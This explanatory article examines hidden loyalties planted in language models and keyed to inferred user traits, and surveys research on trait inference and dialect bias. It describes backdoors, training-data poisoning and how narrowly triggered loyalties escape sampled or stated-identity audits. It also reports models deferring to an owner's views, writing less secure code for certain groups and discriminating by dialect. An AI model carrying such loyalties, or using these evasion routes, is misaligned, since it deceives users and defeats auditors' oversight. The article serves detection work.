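# Hidden loyalties keyed to inferred user traits, and why audits that state the user's identity can miss them

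## What is a hidden loyalty keyed to an inferred trait?

A hidden loyalty, which researchers usually call a secret loyalty, is an undisclosed disposition deliberately put into an AI model to advance a particular actor's interests. That actor, called the *principal*, could be a government, a company or a single politician. The models discussed here are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok. They learn their behaviour from enormous amounts of text instead of following rules written by a programmer, so nobody can find a loyalty by reading the source code.

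A language model also picks up information about its user. Dialect, a first name or the topics of last week's conversation can hint at age, race, sex, wealth or politics, and the model may answer differently because of the hint. A trait that the model guesses in this way, rightly or wrongly, is an *inferred trait*. A hidden loyalty could depend on one. For example, a model might steer users who seem to be Black towards one lender's mortgages and give everyone else sound advice. Most users and most testers would never see anything wrong.

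### The definition and its two dimensions

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance a specific actor's interests without disclosure to operators, auditors or users. That wording alone would cover accidental favouritism. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, a summary of the same work, adds the condition that someone caused the loyalty deliberately.

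The secrecy matters as much as the loyalty. An airline's chatbot that recommends the airline's flights is loyal to the airline, and everybody can see it. Kwon and colleagues think that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny may be able to deal with such open loyalties, but that secret ones are designed to avoid all three and so require technical detection.

Two dimensions describe how such a loyalty behaves. Activation breadth runs from a narrow trigger that the attacker chose in advance to a model that weighs up every conversation for an opening. Action breadth runs from one fixed act to whatever the model judges would help. An invented example for each corner:

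| | One fixed action | Whatever would help the principal |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow activation** | A recipe assistant names one brand of olive oil whenever a message contains a certain hashtag. | A homework tutor behaves normally until a pupil asks about one particular senator. Then it omits a scandal, softens a quotation or changes the subject, as the case allows. |
| **Broad activation** | A travel assistant looks for an opening in every conversation, and always uses it to recommend the same airline. | An office assistant drafts letters, compares bids and summarises the news, and in all of it looks for ways to favour one contractor. |

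The olive-oil assistant has what computer security calls a backdoor: it was trained to give a response chosen by the attacker to a trigger the attacker also chose. The office assistant needs much more. According to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*, the model must represent who the principal is and what the principal wants, recognise an opportunity, judge whether acting is worth the risk of detection, and choose a suitable action. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, reserve the term "secret loyalty" for this demanding kind, and judged when they wrote that models were not yet capable of scheming for an attacker. The wider definition, which covers all four corners, is more useful here because a loyalty keyed to an inferred trait doesn't require scheming. The model has to make a guess about the user, which models do anyway, and then a single fixed action may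 be enough.

Banerjee and Aarne describe a similar case. In their fictional 2028, Chinese intelligence officers poison the training data of a popular coding model so that it inserts exploitable bugs only when it detects signs of American software, such as naming styles peculiar to federal contractors. Nobody tells the model that the code is American. Banerjee and Aarne note that a condition this broad may be met so often that the developer notices the behavior in testing. They suggest that an attacker could address this by requiring a second condition, such as a particular company's name.

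A hidden loyalty keyed to an inferred trait can be hard to find by reading ordinary conversations, because it appears only when the user seems to belong to the target group and the conversation touches the principal's interests. Suppose that one user in ten seems to belong to the group and one conversation in 200 touches those interests. If the two are independent, the loyalty appears in one conversation in 2,000. An auditor who read 1,000 conversations at random would have roughly a 39% chance of seeing at least one case, and a single odd answer would look like noise.

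The list of actors who might plausibly plant a loyalty is long but finite, according to *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats*. An auditor can therefore test for each in turn, though doing so takes resources. Keying the loyalty to a trait makes this search harder. Thirty candidate principals, twenty groups of users and ten topics already make 6,000 combinations, without counting the different ways a user might reveal the trait.

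### Grok 4 and Elon Musk's opinions

In July 2025 users of Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, noticed that it sometimes looked up Musk's views before answering a political question. In *Grok* (2025), the software developer Simon Willison reports reproducing this on his first attempt. He asked which side the model supported in the Israel–Palestine conflict and demanded a one-word answer. The model's reasoning log showed that it searched the social network X for Musk's posts on the subject, and it answered "Israel". The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) gathered similar reports about abortion, immigration and the First Amendment. Grok did not search for Musk's views when asked about the best type of mango, and it did not always do so for political questions. Willison also came across a run in which it looked for its own earlier statements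 and answered "Palestine". These were single runs that users shared, so they don't show how often the behaviour occurred.

To check whether a secret instruction was responsible, Willison got the model to print its system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer places before every conversation. The prompt didn't mention Musk, and it included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that Grok "knew" that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and so turned to Musk when a question called for an opinion of its own. xAI gave much the same explanation. In a statement that Fortune (2025) printed, the company said the model reasoned that as an AI it had no opinion, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so as to align itself with the company. The Decoder reported that xAI had already called this behavior contrary to its desired policy.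 xAI now added an instruction to answer from independent analysis and not from Musk's stated beliefs.

Grok 4 deferred to one powerful person, and xAI had not told users about it. If xAI's account is right, nobody planted the behaviour, so it falls short of a hidden loyalty. xAI had the most to lose from a different explanation, but Willison had reached the same conclusion as xAI before it published its account. Anyone who opened the reasoning log could also see the deference, and according to the reports, it depended on the question asked, not on a guess about who was asking.

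When Willison changed "who do you support" to "who should one support", he got a long answer with a table of arguments for both sides. An auditor who had used only the second wording might well have passed the model.

### Personalisation, bias or loyalty

From the outside, a hidden loyalty can look just like personalisation or unintended bias. *AI Chatbots push pricier flights to wealthy users, study finds* (The News International, 2026) describes an experiment with shopping agents in which the flights Claude Opus 4.8 suggested cost $198 more on average when the customer's profile pointed to wealth than when it pointed to a low income. The model may have been personalising its suggestions on the assumption that a rich traveller would pay for a better connection, which some customers would welcome. It may instead have picked up an unintended bias from an association between wealth and expensive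 things. Or an airline might have arranged for the model to steer wealthy customers to pricier flights. Nothing in the article suggests that an airline did this, but the price gap alone can't rule it out.

To separate these explanations, an auditor should first look for a beneficiary by swapping the sellers, so that a different airline offers the expensive ticket. If the model still recommends the expensive ticket, it is responding to price. If it recommends the same airline whatever the price, its recommendations benefit that airline in particular.

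A model can favor someone without anyone having planned it, though. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, ran about 20,000 queries on four widely used models and found that they overwhelmingly paired positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives rather than with those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers reached the models through the programming interface that software developers use. That fits Willison's guess about Grok, since a chatbot's standing instructions usually include who made it, and a model reached through the bare interface usually doesn't get that information. An auditor who tested only through the interface would therefore have missed the preference. Governments can benefit even less directly, without anyone altering the model. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media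 control influences large language models*, showed in six studies that state control of the press already shapes what models write, through the text they learn from.

An auditor can next look for concealment by reading what the developer has published, asking the model for its reasons, and checking whether those reasons hold up. If the model's stated reason is the baggage allowance, but its recommendation changes only with the user's apparent wealth, that reason is false. Models' explanations of their ordinary biases can also be false, so a false reason is weak evidence of a hidden loyalty unless someone benefits from the recommendation. A sponsored recommendation has a beneficiary and a deliberate cause, but it is a hidden loyalty only if nobody discloses it.

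Intent is the hardest to establish because it is a fact about people, and the evidence for it is in training data, access logs, contracts and testimony. The model's answers can make intent more or less plausible, but they seldom settle the matter. For example, a model that favours one lender, only for one group of users and only on refinancing, is hard to produce by accident.

The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 shows why a model's answers alone may not reveal whether it has a hidden loyalty. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes tests in which the security firm CrowdStrike gave the model coding tasks with added details that were irrelevant to the code. Some details were bland, such as "for a financial institution", and others were politically sensitive in China, such as "run by Uyghurs", according to Lawfare. Without trigger words, the model wrote vulnerable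 code 19% of the time. When the request said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate of severe vulnerabilities was 27.2%, as The Hacker News (2025) reported. Mentioning the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also made the code significantly less secure. The Chinese government is a possible beneficiary, but the same numbers could come from a model that learned to treat these subjects as forbidden and does worse work whenever one comes up, even if nobody wanted it to write insecure code.

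### From cue to answer

A little notation shows where an audit can go wrong. Call anything in the input that signals a trait a *cue*, *c*. A cue is explicit if it names the trait ("I am 70") and implicit if it only suggests it. Let *t̂* be the trait that the model infers, with the hat as a reminder that it is a guess, let *r* be the request, and let *a* be the answer. Then:

*c* → *t̂*

(*t̂*, *r*) → *a*

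A loyalty keyed to an inferred trait adds a condition to the second line. If the inferred trait *t̂* falls in the target group and *r* involves the principal's interests, the answer *a* favours the principal. Otherwise, *a* is the ordinary answer.

Here the behaviour depends on the trait the model infers, whether or not the user has it. A white user whom the model infers to be Black from their writing would get the lender's sales pitch, and a Black user whom it doesn't infer to be Black would get the sound advice. Training may also have created a shortcut, *c* → *a*, that ties the behaviour directly to a turn of phrase without the model inferring anything about the user. The two routes can look identical to someone who sees only the answers.

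A *stated-identity audit* tells the model the user's group in words and compares its answers across groups. The auditor might write:

> I am a Black woman. Should I refinance my mortgage with Bank A or Bank B?

The auditor then changes "Black woman" to "white man", leaves the rest alone, runs both versions many times and counts how often the model picks each bank. This test is easy to run and repeat, and it is clear which trait the auditor varied. But because the auditor states the trait explicitly, the model doesn't have to infer it. The test covers the second line of the chain but not the first, and assumes that a model told about a trait will behave like a model that guessed it.

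In a *matched-guise test*, the auditor presents the same content in two dialects or styles, without stating the user's trait, and compares the model's responses. One version of the mortgage question might read "I been looking at these two banks and I'm tryna see which one better", and the other "I have been looking at these two banks and I am trying to see which one is better". The model has to infer the trait itself, if it infers one at all, so the test covers both the inference and the response to it. The results are harder to interpret, because dialect can suggest class, region and age as well as race, and a difference in the answers doesn't show which of these the model picked up.

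Audits that state the user's identity can be useful. CrowdStrike's trigger phrases explicitly named the group, and the effect appeared. But we can't tell from that result whether Uyghur names in a code file, without any comment on them, would have had the same effect.

Real accounts contain cues that auditors would not think to write. Just before the 2026 American midterm elections, Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP) had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same election questions to their own accounts, twice with memory of past conversations turned on and twice with it off. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) explains that the researchers asked participants about their politics but never passed the replies to ChatGPT, so any information it had about their politics came from earlier conversations. CITP says that audits of the political information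 chatbots give typically ignore this kind of personalisation.

### Has anyone found one?

No. As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly shown that a deployed model carries a planted loyalty keyed to an inferred trait.

Most of the parts of such a loyalty exist separately. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put text into public code repositories that DeepSeek-R1 later trained on, which planted a way around the model's safety guardrails. This backdoor was in a deployed model, though it served any user who knew about it rather than a principal. In November 2026, Microsoft researchers demonstrated a technique for implanting a backdoor through small changes to a model, without retraining, as described in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026). Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret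 Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, planted a loyalty to a politician in their own test models.

No case is known, but how reassuring that is depends on how hard people have looked and which cues they used. If an auditor had asked our imaginary mortgage adviser about refinancing a thousand times, in standard English and from a fresh account, every answer would have been sound.

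## How well can language models tell who a user is?

A model with a loyalty keyed to an inferred trait must first infer that trait. A two-year-old open model can usually name a person's country from months of their chat history. It does moderately well on gender and badly on age. A single neutral question usually gives a model no evidence about who the user is, but many models will still guess when asked.

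Accuracy figures mean little without a baseline. If two thirds of users are men, a program that always answers "man" will be right two thirds of the time. Researchers call this the majority-class baseline, and a model shows skill only to the extent that its accuracy is higher.

### Reddit profiles in 2023

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Memorization*, gave nine models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked them to infer eight personal traits. OpenAI's GPT-4 did best, with 85.5% of its first guesses correct. It was right about sex 98% of the time, place of birth 93%, location 86%, age 78%, education 68% and income 63%. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4 places a writer in Melbourne based on a complaint about waiting to make a "hook turn" on the way to work.

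These numbers overstate how well the models can infer users' traits. The researchers made the answer key themselves by reading the same profiles, and they scored only the traits they felt quite certain about. People whose comments didn't reveal a trait were therefore left out rather than counted as failures, and at most 311 of the 520 profiles had a label for sex. The main results also lack a majority-class baseline, so the 98% for sex would be much less impressive if most of the labelled commenters were men.

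The researchers also ran the comments through a commercial anonymiser that deleted every place name it detected, and GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time. In another experiment, they told GPT-4 to chat pleasantly with simulated users while steering the conversation towards their home, age and sex. It worked out 59% of these traits, although the simulated users had instructions not to reveal them. A chatbot can therefore ask questions that draw out cues instead of waiting for users to volunteer them.

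### A thousand ChatGPT histories

Reddit comments differ from chatbot conversations, and researchers' impressions of strangers are an unreliable check on a model's guesses. Zaman and Garimella (2026) addressed both problems in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*. They collected the complete ChatGPT histories of 1,057 paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, along with each person's age bracket, gender and country. They used Meta's open model Llama 3.3 70B to remove every message in which users described themselves ("As a 25 year old woman..."), then asked the same model to guess the users' traits from the remaining messages.

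They report the results as F1 scores, which the guesses about women can illustrate. Llama labelled 237 people as women, and 181 of them were. Its *precision*, the share of those guesses that were right, was therefore 0.76. The group contained 360 women, so its *recall*, the share of women it found, was 0.50. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.764 × 0.503 ÷ (0.764 + 0.503) ≈ 0.61

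F1 scores run from 0 to 1. A model can't score well by guessing "woman" for everybody, or by guessing it only in the most obvious cases. The table gives weighted F1, which averages the groups' scores in proportion to their size.

| Trait | Always guessing the largest group | Conventional classifier, whole history | Llama, first 5% of history | Llama, whole history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.86 |
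| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.51 |

Llama got the country right for 81% of people, compared with 43% for always answering "India". For gender it scored 76%, a real but modest improvement on the 66% from always answering "man". For age it scored 52%, compared with 40% for always giving the most common answer, and it barely beat the conventional classifier, which used word frequencies, writing style and topics. That classifier had the advantage of being trained on labelled people from the same group, while Llama was given no examples.

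Language partly explains the country score. Brazilians tend to write to ChatGPT in Portuguese, which considerably narrows the possible countries. Removing self-descriptions also leaves other clues in place, such as local slang or a question about prices in naira.

The first 5% of a history contained most of the signal for country and gender. The donated collection held 1.24 million messages, so 5% of an average history is about 50 messages. That is a small number for someone who uses ChatGPT every day, but far more than an auditor types into a fresh account. More text didn't always help. Llama identified 94% of the Brazilians from a quarter of their history but only 81% from all of it.

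For 212 of the Indian volunteers, Zaman and Garimella also had Google and YouTube histories and more personal details. From the ChatGPT logs, Llama scored 0.78 on education, 0.71 on religion, 0.56 on income and 0.52 on 2024 election vote. It predicted education and voting better from these logs than from the search and video histories, but it predicted income better from Google searches and religion better from YouTube searches. The paper gives no majority-class baseline for these four traits. If most of the volunteers were Hindu graduates, guessing "Hindu" and "graduate" every time might have scored nearly as well on religion and education.

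Two things suggest that a current chatbot could do better than this. Today's best models are far ahead of Llama 3.3, although some might decline to guess. Real chatbots also see the self-descriptions that the researchers removed. Llama classified about a third of all messages as containing personal information, mostly about work, study, habits and moods. Only 0.3% of those messages stated the user's gender outright.

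### Whom the model gets wrong

Llama's mistakes weren't random. Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the short explanations that it gave with its guesses, and found four stereotypes:

- Technical subjects, such as Linux or finance, suggested a man.
- Advanced technical skill suggested somebody in the West.
- Fluent English without local expressions suggested an American.
- Modern software and current interests suggested somebody young.

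Explanations like these are weak evidence by themselves, but the errors match the stereotypes. Llama correctly identified only half of the 360 women. It classified 165 as men and gave no usable answer for the few others it missed. It classified only 56 of the 697 men as women. It failed to identify a quarter of the Nigerians and nearly half of the Pakistanis. Of its 200 wrong answers about country, 113 named the United States or Britain, where none of the volunteers lived. It didn't correctly identify any of the 59 people aged 45 or over.

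The volunteers came from a crowdworking site and were younger, better at English and more comfortable with technology than most people in their countries. A 50-year-old who does online piecework and asks about 3D modelling is unusual for that age. Llama might identify more typical 50-year-olds more accurately, but it would still misread users like the ones it got wrong here.

### Which details give a trait away

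Chat histories are too messy to show which details reveal who a user is. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled test with job applications. They had a model write 100 CVs, without names, for real vacancies in Singapore, then added a few lines about languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. These lines suggested the applicant's ethnicity (Chinese, Malay, Indian or Caucasian) and whether the applicant was a man or a woman. The additions produced 4,000 versions and left the qualifications unchanged.

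The researchers asked models to guess users' ethnicity and gender. The models' macro-F1 scores, which give each group equal weight, ranged from 0.925 to 0.997 on ethnicity and from 0.911 to 0.980 on gender. Always giving the same answer would score 0.10 with four groups of equal size and 0.33 with two. Without the added lines, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.130 on ethnicity and 0.472 on gender, about what blind guessing would produce.

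The models inferred ethnicity almost entirely from the languages a user listed. One line listing Mandarin or Tamil was enough, and the other details added almost nothing. For gender, Gemini's score rose gradually, from 0.474 with languages alone to 0.774 when activities were added, 0.861 with volunteering and 0.980 with hobbies. No single hobby is enough to identify gender, but several weak clues together nearly are, so deleting the one or two most revealing details may still leave gender easy to infer.

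The CVs were easy, though. The researchers deliberately chose stereotyped details, such as baking for women and building PCs for men, and human volunteers did about as well as the models. The scores show that models recognise familiar associations, but don't establish that they could infer the same traits from an ordinary CV.

Tan and colleagues then had 18 models act as recruiters. In one test, each model compared a CV that contained the extra lines with the same CV without them. Chinese men did best, with an average rank of 1.3 among the eight groups, and Indian candidates did worst. The gap was modest, with win rates differing by about seven percentage points between the best- and worst-treated groups. In a second test, the models scored each CV separately, and Malay women ranked last. Some of the details might reasonably count in a candidate's favour, such as a robotics club, which suggests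 technical interest. But the Chinese version still won most often in all four models tested on CVs that differed only in the language listed, even though no job required a language.

The experiment can't show whether the models inferred the candidate's ethnicity and acted on it, or favored CVs that mention Mandarin without inferring ethnicity, as in the shortcut from cue to answer described earlier.

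### Guessing from nothing

In *DAIQ*, Panda, Patel and colleagues (2025) collected 212 questions that contain no cues about the person asking, such as "How do I improve my credit score?" They asked 18 models to work out the writer's gender, race, social class and education, and whether the writer lived in a city. The right answer was always that there was no way to tell.

GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Grok 4 guessed the user's traits nearly every time, while GPT-5 almost always declined. Bigger models weren't reliably more careful. Some models guessed certain traits much more often than others. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, for example, rarely guessed race or gender but guessed the writer's education level for over 95% of the questions. When models did guess, they mostly described a well-off, well-educated white man in a city. In one exception, a model labeled the writer of a question about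 going on a cruise as a woman, and its stated reason was that women plan holidays in advance.

Panda and colleagues told the models to guess, so a high rate of guessing partly reflects the models following instructions. When the models were told to abstain if the evidence was insufficient, they made almost no guesses about race and gender. The study therefore doesn't show how often models make such guesses without being asked.

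Panda and colleagues compared three models' ordinary answers with the answers they gave when told that the user was a man or a woman. The ordinary answer was slightly closer to the version for whichever gender the model had guessed. When GPT-4.1 mini had guessed "man", the average distance was 0.93 from the man's version and 0.96 from the woman's. The equivalent figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro were 0.89 and 0.90. Panda and colleagues interpret this as silent personalisation, but there is a more mundane explanation. Suppose the question is about setting up a server, and the model associates servers with men. Telling it that the user is a man changes little, while telling it that the user is a woman might add a paragraph about women in technology. The ordinary answer would then be closer to the man's version even if the model had assumed nothing about the user.

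### A guess the model never states

GPT-5 may have formed an impression of the user even when it refused to answer. A model can represent something about the user internally, and that representation can affect its answers without being stated. Researchers have to examine the model's internal activity to look for such representations.

As a language model reads, it converts the text into long lists of numbers called activations. In Llama 2 Chat 13B, each layer of the network produces 5,120 of them for every word or fragment of a word. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, checked whether those numbers contained a "user model", meaning a representation of the person in the conversation. They trained *probes*, simple classifiers that take the activations *x*, multiply each number by a learned weight, add up the results and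 convert the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(*θ* · *x*)

Here *θ* is the list of weights and σ is a function that maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A probe this simple can't do much computation, so if it can separate men from women, the activations must already encode gender fairly directly.

On conversations held out from training, the probes were right 98% of the time about age group, 94% about gender, 96% about education and 97% about social class. To get these readings, the researchers added the words "I think the gender of this user is" (or age, and so on) to the end of the conversation, which prompts the model to guess. A second set of probes read the activations at the end of the user's own message, with nothing added. They scored between 91% and 96%, and are better evidence that the information is present when the model is preparing to answer.

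Information can be present without having any effect, so Chen and colleagues also changed it. The weights of a probe define a direction in the space of activations, and researchers can push the model along that direction while it writes:

*x̂* = *x* + *N v*

where *v* is the direction, for example towards "low social class", and *N* is the strength of the push. The wording of the conversation stays exactly the same. The researchers did this for 30 questions per trait, in opposite directions, and had GPT-4 judge which answer suited which kind of user. With the second set of probes, it matched them correctly in 93% to 100% of cases. In one example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. After a push towards low social class, it claimed that there were no direct flights.

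The study's most important result for hidden loyalties concerns a direction inside the model that represented the user's apparent wealth. Moving along this direction changed what the model told the user about flights, even though no one had mentioned money. The intervention was artificial and strong, so it shows that such a representation can change answers, but not how much it does so in normal use.

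The researchers had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 generate the training conversations, with instructions such as "Make sure the conversation reflects this user's gender." A probe trained on that material may have learned the models' stereotypes of women and men. The results with real people were much weaker. Nineteen volunteers chatted with the system, and after six turns the probes were right 78% of the time, averaged over age, gender and education. All 19 had degrees, at least 17 were adults under 65, and 11 were women. Always guessing "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

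The errors were uneven here too. Averaged over whole conversations, the probes were right about men 70% of the time and about women 59% of the time. Two years later, Zaman and Garimella also found higher accuracy for men when they asked a newer Llama model directly for the user's gender.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI openly infers one user trait, age, and changes ChatGPT accordingly. In January 2026, it began to estimate which accounts belong to people under 18. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), a dedicated model uses how long the account has existed, the times of day when it is active, patterns of use and the age the user gave. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics the user discusses.

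If the model estimates that a user may be a minor, ChatGPT restricts graphic violence, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous viral challenges and content that promotes extreme dieting. Since August, the account also moves to a separate version, ChatGPT for Teens, which avoids romantic language and doesn't imply that it has feelings (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT for Teens*). When the estimate is uncertain, ChatGPT defaults to the more restricted experience.

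OpenAI's age-prediction system uses an inferred trait to determine how a mass-market chatbot behaves, and the inference can override what the user has said. OpenAI states that the system may treat an account as a teenager's even if the owner gave an adult's date of birth. An auditor who entered a 1985 birth date and then asked about homework for two weeks could therefore end up testing the teenagers' version. The system isn't a hidden loyalty, because OpenAI announced it and explains its purpose, and users can look up their age category in the settings.

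OpenAI says its age prediction is "not perfect", but neither of its pages gives an error rate. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who got stuck in teen mode. They can get out by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside verification company, so they have to hand over more personal data to correct the error.

### When the guess is wrong

An adult whom the system mistakes for a teenager gets the same restrictions as a real teenager. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the system also took one man for a woman and kept suggesting dresses for a birthday party. The researchers repeatedly saw that when a probe was wrong about the user, its reading still matched the chatbot's behavior. Three participants found that the answers became longer and more detailed once they set the user's gender to male.

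Zaman and Garimella argue that inference costs people who fit the stereotypes their privacy, because a model can identify them from routine questions. It also harms people who don't fit, because they get treated as someone they are not. For example, a Nigerian programmer whom a system classifies as American may see the wrong prices, laws and job advertisements, and has no obvious way to find out why.

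The same errors would determine which users a hidden loyalty reached. Suppose somebody had planted one in Llama 3.3 that favoured a certain lender whenever the model guessed that the user was a woman, and that the guesses were those in this study. The loyalty would have affected 181 of the 360 women (50%) and 56 of the 697 men (8%). An auditor who compared the answers that real women and men received would find a 42-percentage-point difference in how often the lender was favoured, even though the loyalty fired every time the model guessed "woman".

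The comparison would fail completely for other targets. A loyalty aimed at people over 45 would have missed all 59 of them. One aimed at Americans would have reached 98 people who all lived in Brazil, India, Nigeria or Pakistan.

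## Do models answer differently by dialect, name and conversation history?

Yes, but the differences are usually small when a model deals with one person at a time. They can be much larger when it compares two people.

Most of the differences below are statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would rarely produce them. That doesn't make them large. Suppose a model's salary recommendations have a standard deviation of $2,000 from one conversation to the next, and a researcher compares 4,000 conversations with women and 4,000 with men. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is:

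2,000 × √(1/4,000 + 1/4,000) ≈ $45

Any gap above about $88 would then count as significant, though hardly anyone negotiating a $90,000 salary would care about it.

### Dialect

The matched-guise test comes from sociolinguistics, where people listen to recordings in two dialects or languages and describe the speakers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted it for language models. They studied African American English, a dialect with its own grammar, such as "be" for things that happen habitually. The test has four steps:

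1. Take 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. One tweet begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its translation begins "I am so happy when I wake up".
2. Put each text into an unfinished sentence, such as "a person who says [text] tends to be".
3. Record the probability that the model gives to various next words, such as "intelligent" or "lazy".
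4. Compare the probabilities for the two versions.

The score for a word *x* is the average, over all the pairs, of

log [*P*(*x* | African American English) ÷ *P*(*x* | standard English)]

A positive score means the model associates the word more with the dialect. The prompt never mentions race and the two texts mean the same thing, so any consistent difference must come from the dialect. Speakers of different dialects often talk about different things, so the researchers also ran a version with unrelated tweets in each dialect and got similar results.

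The preprint *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reports tests of 12 versions of five language models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, using adjectives from a series of studies of American racial stereotypes that began in 1933. It lists the five adjectives each model associated most strongly with speakers of African American English. For GPT-4, these were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the researchers asked GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the top five were "passionate", "intelligent", "ambitious", "artistic" and "brilliant".

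Human feedback, the training stage in which people rate a model's answers, seems to have widened this gap. On a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive), the adjectives openly applied to African Americans averaged 0.22 for GPT-3 and 1.05 for its successor GPT-3.5, which had this training. The average for dialect speakers barely changed, from −1.15 to −1.03. Larger models also showed less open prejudice but more hidden prejudice. An audit that only asked these models about Black people would have found the problem nearly solved and missed the prejudice against dialect speakers.

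Hofmann and colleagues then asked the models to make decisions. In the jobs task, the models matched the writers of the tweets to occupations. They associated the dialect least with jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist and professor, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. The strength of a job's association with the dialect explained about 19% of the variation in job prestige.

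In the court task, the models had to convict or acquit a defendant based only on a tweet the defendant had written. They convicted 68.7% of those who wrote in African American English and 62.1% of those who wrote in standard English. When told that the defendant had committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment for 27.7% of the first group and 22.8% of the second.

These gaps of 6.6 and 4.9 percentage points are real, but the trials are very artificial. A model that convicts 62% of people on the evidence of an unrelated tweet is choosing between two words, with odds that shift by dialect, rather than weighing evidence. Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects, which they tested with Appalachian English among others, nor a bias against garbled text could account for the stereotypes.

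### Newer models and other dialects

Models newer than GPT-4 have similar biases. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (Bui, Holtermann and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini, with 350 Wikipedia articles in seven dialects, such as Bavarian and Low German, and standard German versions of the same texts. It presented each model with two writers and asked, for example, which should visit a careers stall for psychiatrists and which should visit one for farmworkers. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no bias, GPT-5 Mini scored 0.91 on the education questions, so it made the stereotypical choice about 95% of the time. Within each model family, whenever the larger and smaller versions differed significantly on decisions based on dialect text, the larger one was more biased.

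These results look far worse than the American court results, but the design exaggerates small preferences. With two writers and two stalls, a model can choose the standard German writer for psychiatry every time, even if it prefers that writer only slightly.

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) measured this effect directly in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*. They had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rate Hofmann's paired tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first separately and then side by side. They report the results as Cohen's *d*, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

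When the models rated tweets separately, most effects were small to moderate. The gap in how articulate the tweets seemed was among the largest, at 0.59 to 0.69. When DeepSeek-V3 rated tweets side by side, its effects were 52% larger on average, and they exceeded 0.5 on 11 of the 12 traits, up from eight. The other two models also showed wider gaps on most traits, although additional versions of Llama didn't consistently follow the pattern. Recruiters therefore take more risk when they ask a model to rank applicants than when they ask it to score each application separately.

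Both studies also seem to contradict Hofmann and colleagues about explicit labels. In the German decision task, naming a dialect produced more bias than using it in 88% of the cases where the two differed significantly. Kondapally and colleagues found the same for two of their three models in side-by-side comparisons, but not reliably when the models rated tweets separately. The contradiction may arise partly because Hofmann's team named a race, while the later researchers named a dialect. Bui and colleagues point out that safety work tends to concentrate on racism and sexism, so models may have had far more training in how to talk about Black people than in how to talk about Bavarians.

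The clearest example of a highly statistically significant but small effect concerns housing. In *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, Abdullah and Orji (2026) gave ten open models 260 sentences in four varieties of English and measured how strongly the models associated each writer with words such as "reliable" and "shady". African American English raised the probability of a negative adjective by about 17% on average, and Nigerian Pidgin by about 13%. With 582,400 scores, one comparison reached a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁷⁰, but dialect explained less than 0.3% of the variation in every comparison. The dialect effects were only modestly larger than the differences between "the person who likes red" and "the person who likes blue".

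Nigerian Standard English had the opposite effect to Pidgin, making negative adjectives less likely than standard American English did. If the models had reacted only to an inference that the writer was Nigerian, the two should have had similar effects. The models may instead have inferred education or class, or have reacted to unfamiliar text without inferring anything. Pidgin made both "loud" and "quiet" more likely for a prospective roommate, which is hard to explain as a stereotype. The results may also partly reflect how a language model writes Nigerian English, since one wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them.

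All these experiments test how a model judges a stranger. They don't show whether someone who writes in a dialect gets worse answers to their own questions, and there is less evidence on that. Abdullah and Orji describe a 2024 study by Fleisig and colleagues in which native speakers of ten varieties of English judged replies from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and found the replies to less prestigious varieties more stereotyping and condescending. But *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (Kearney, Binns and Gal, 2025) cites a study of recommendations for universities and places to live that found no significant difference between African American and standard English.

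### Names

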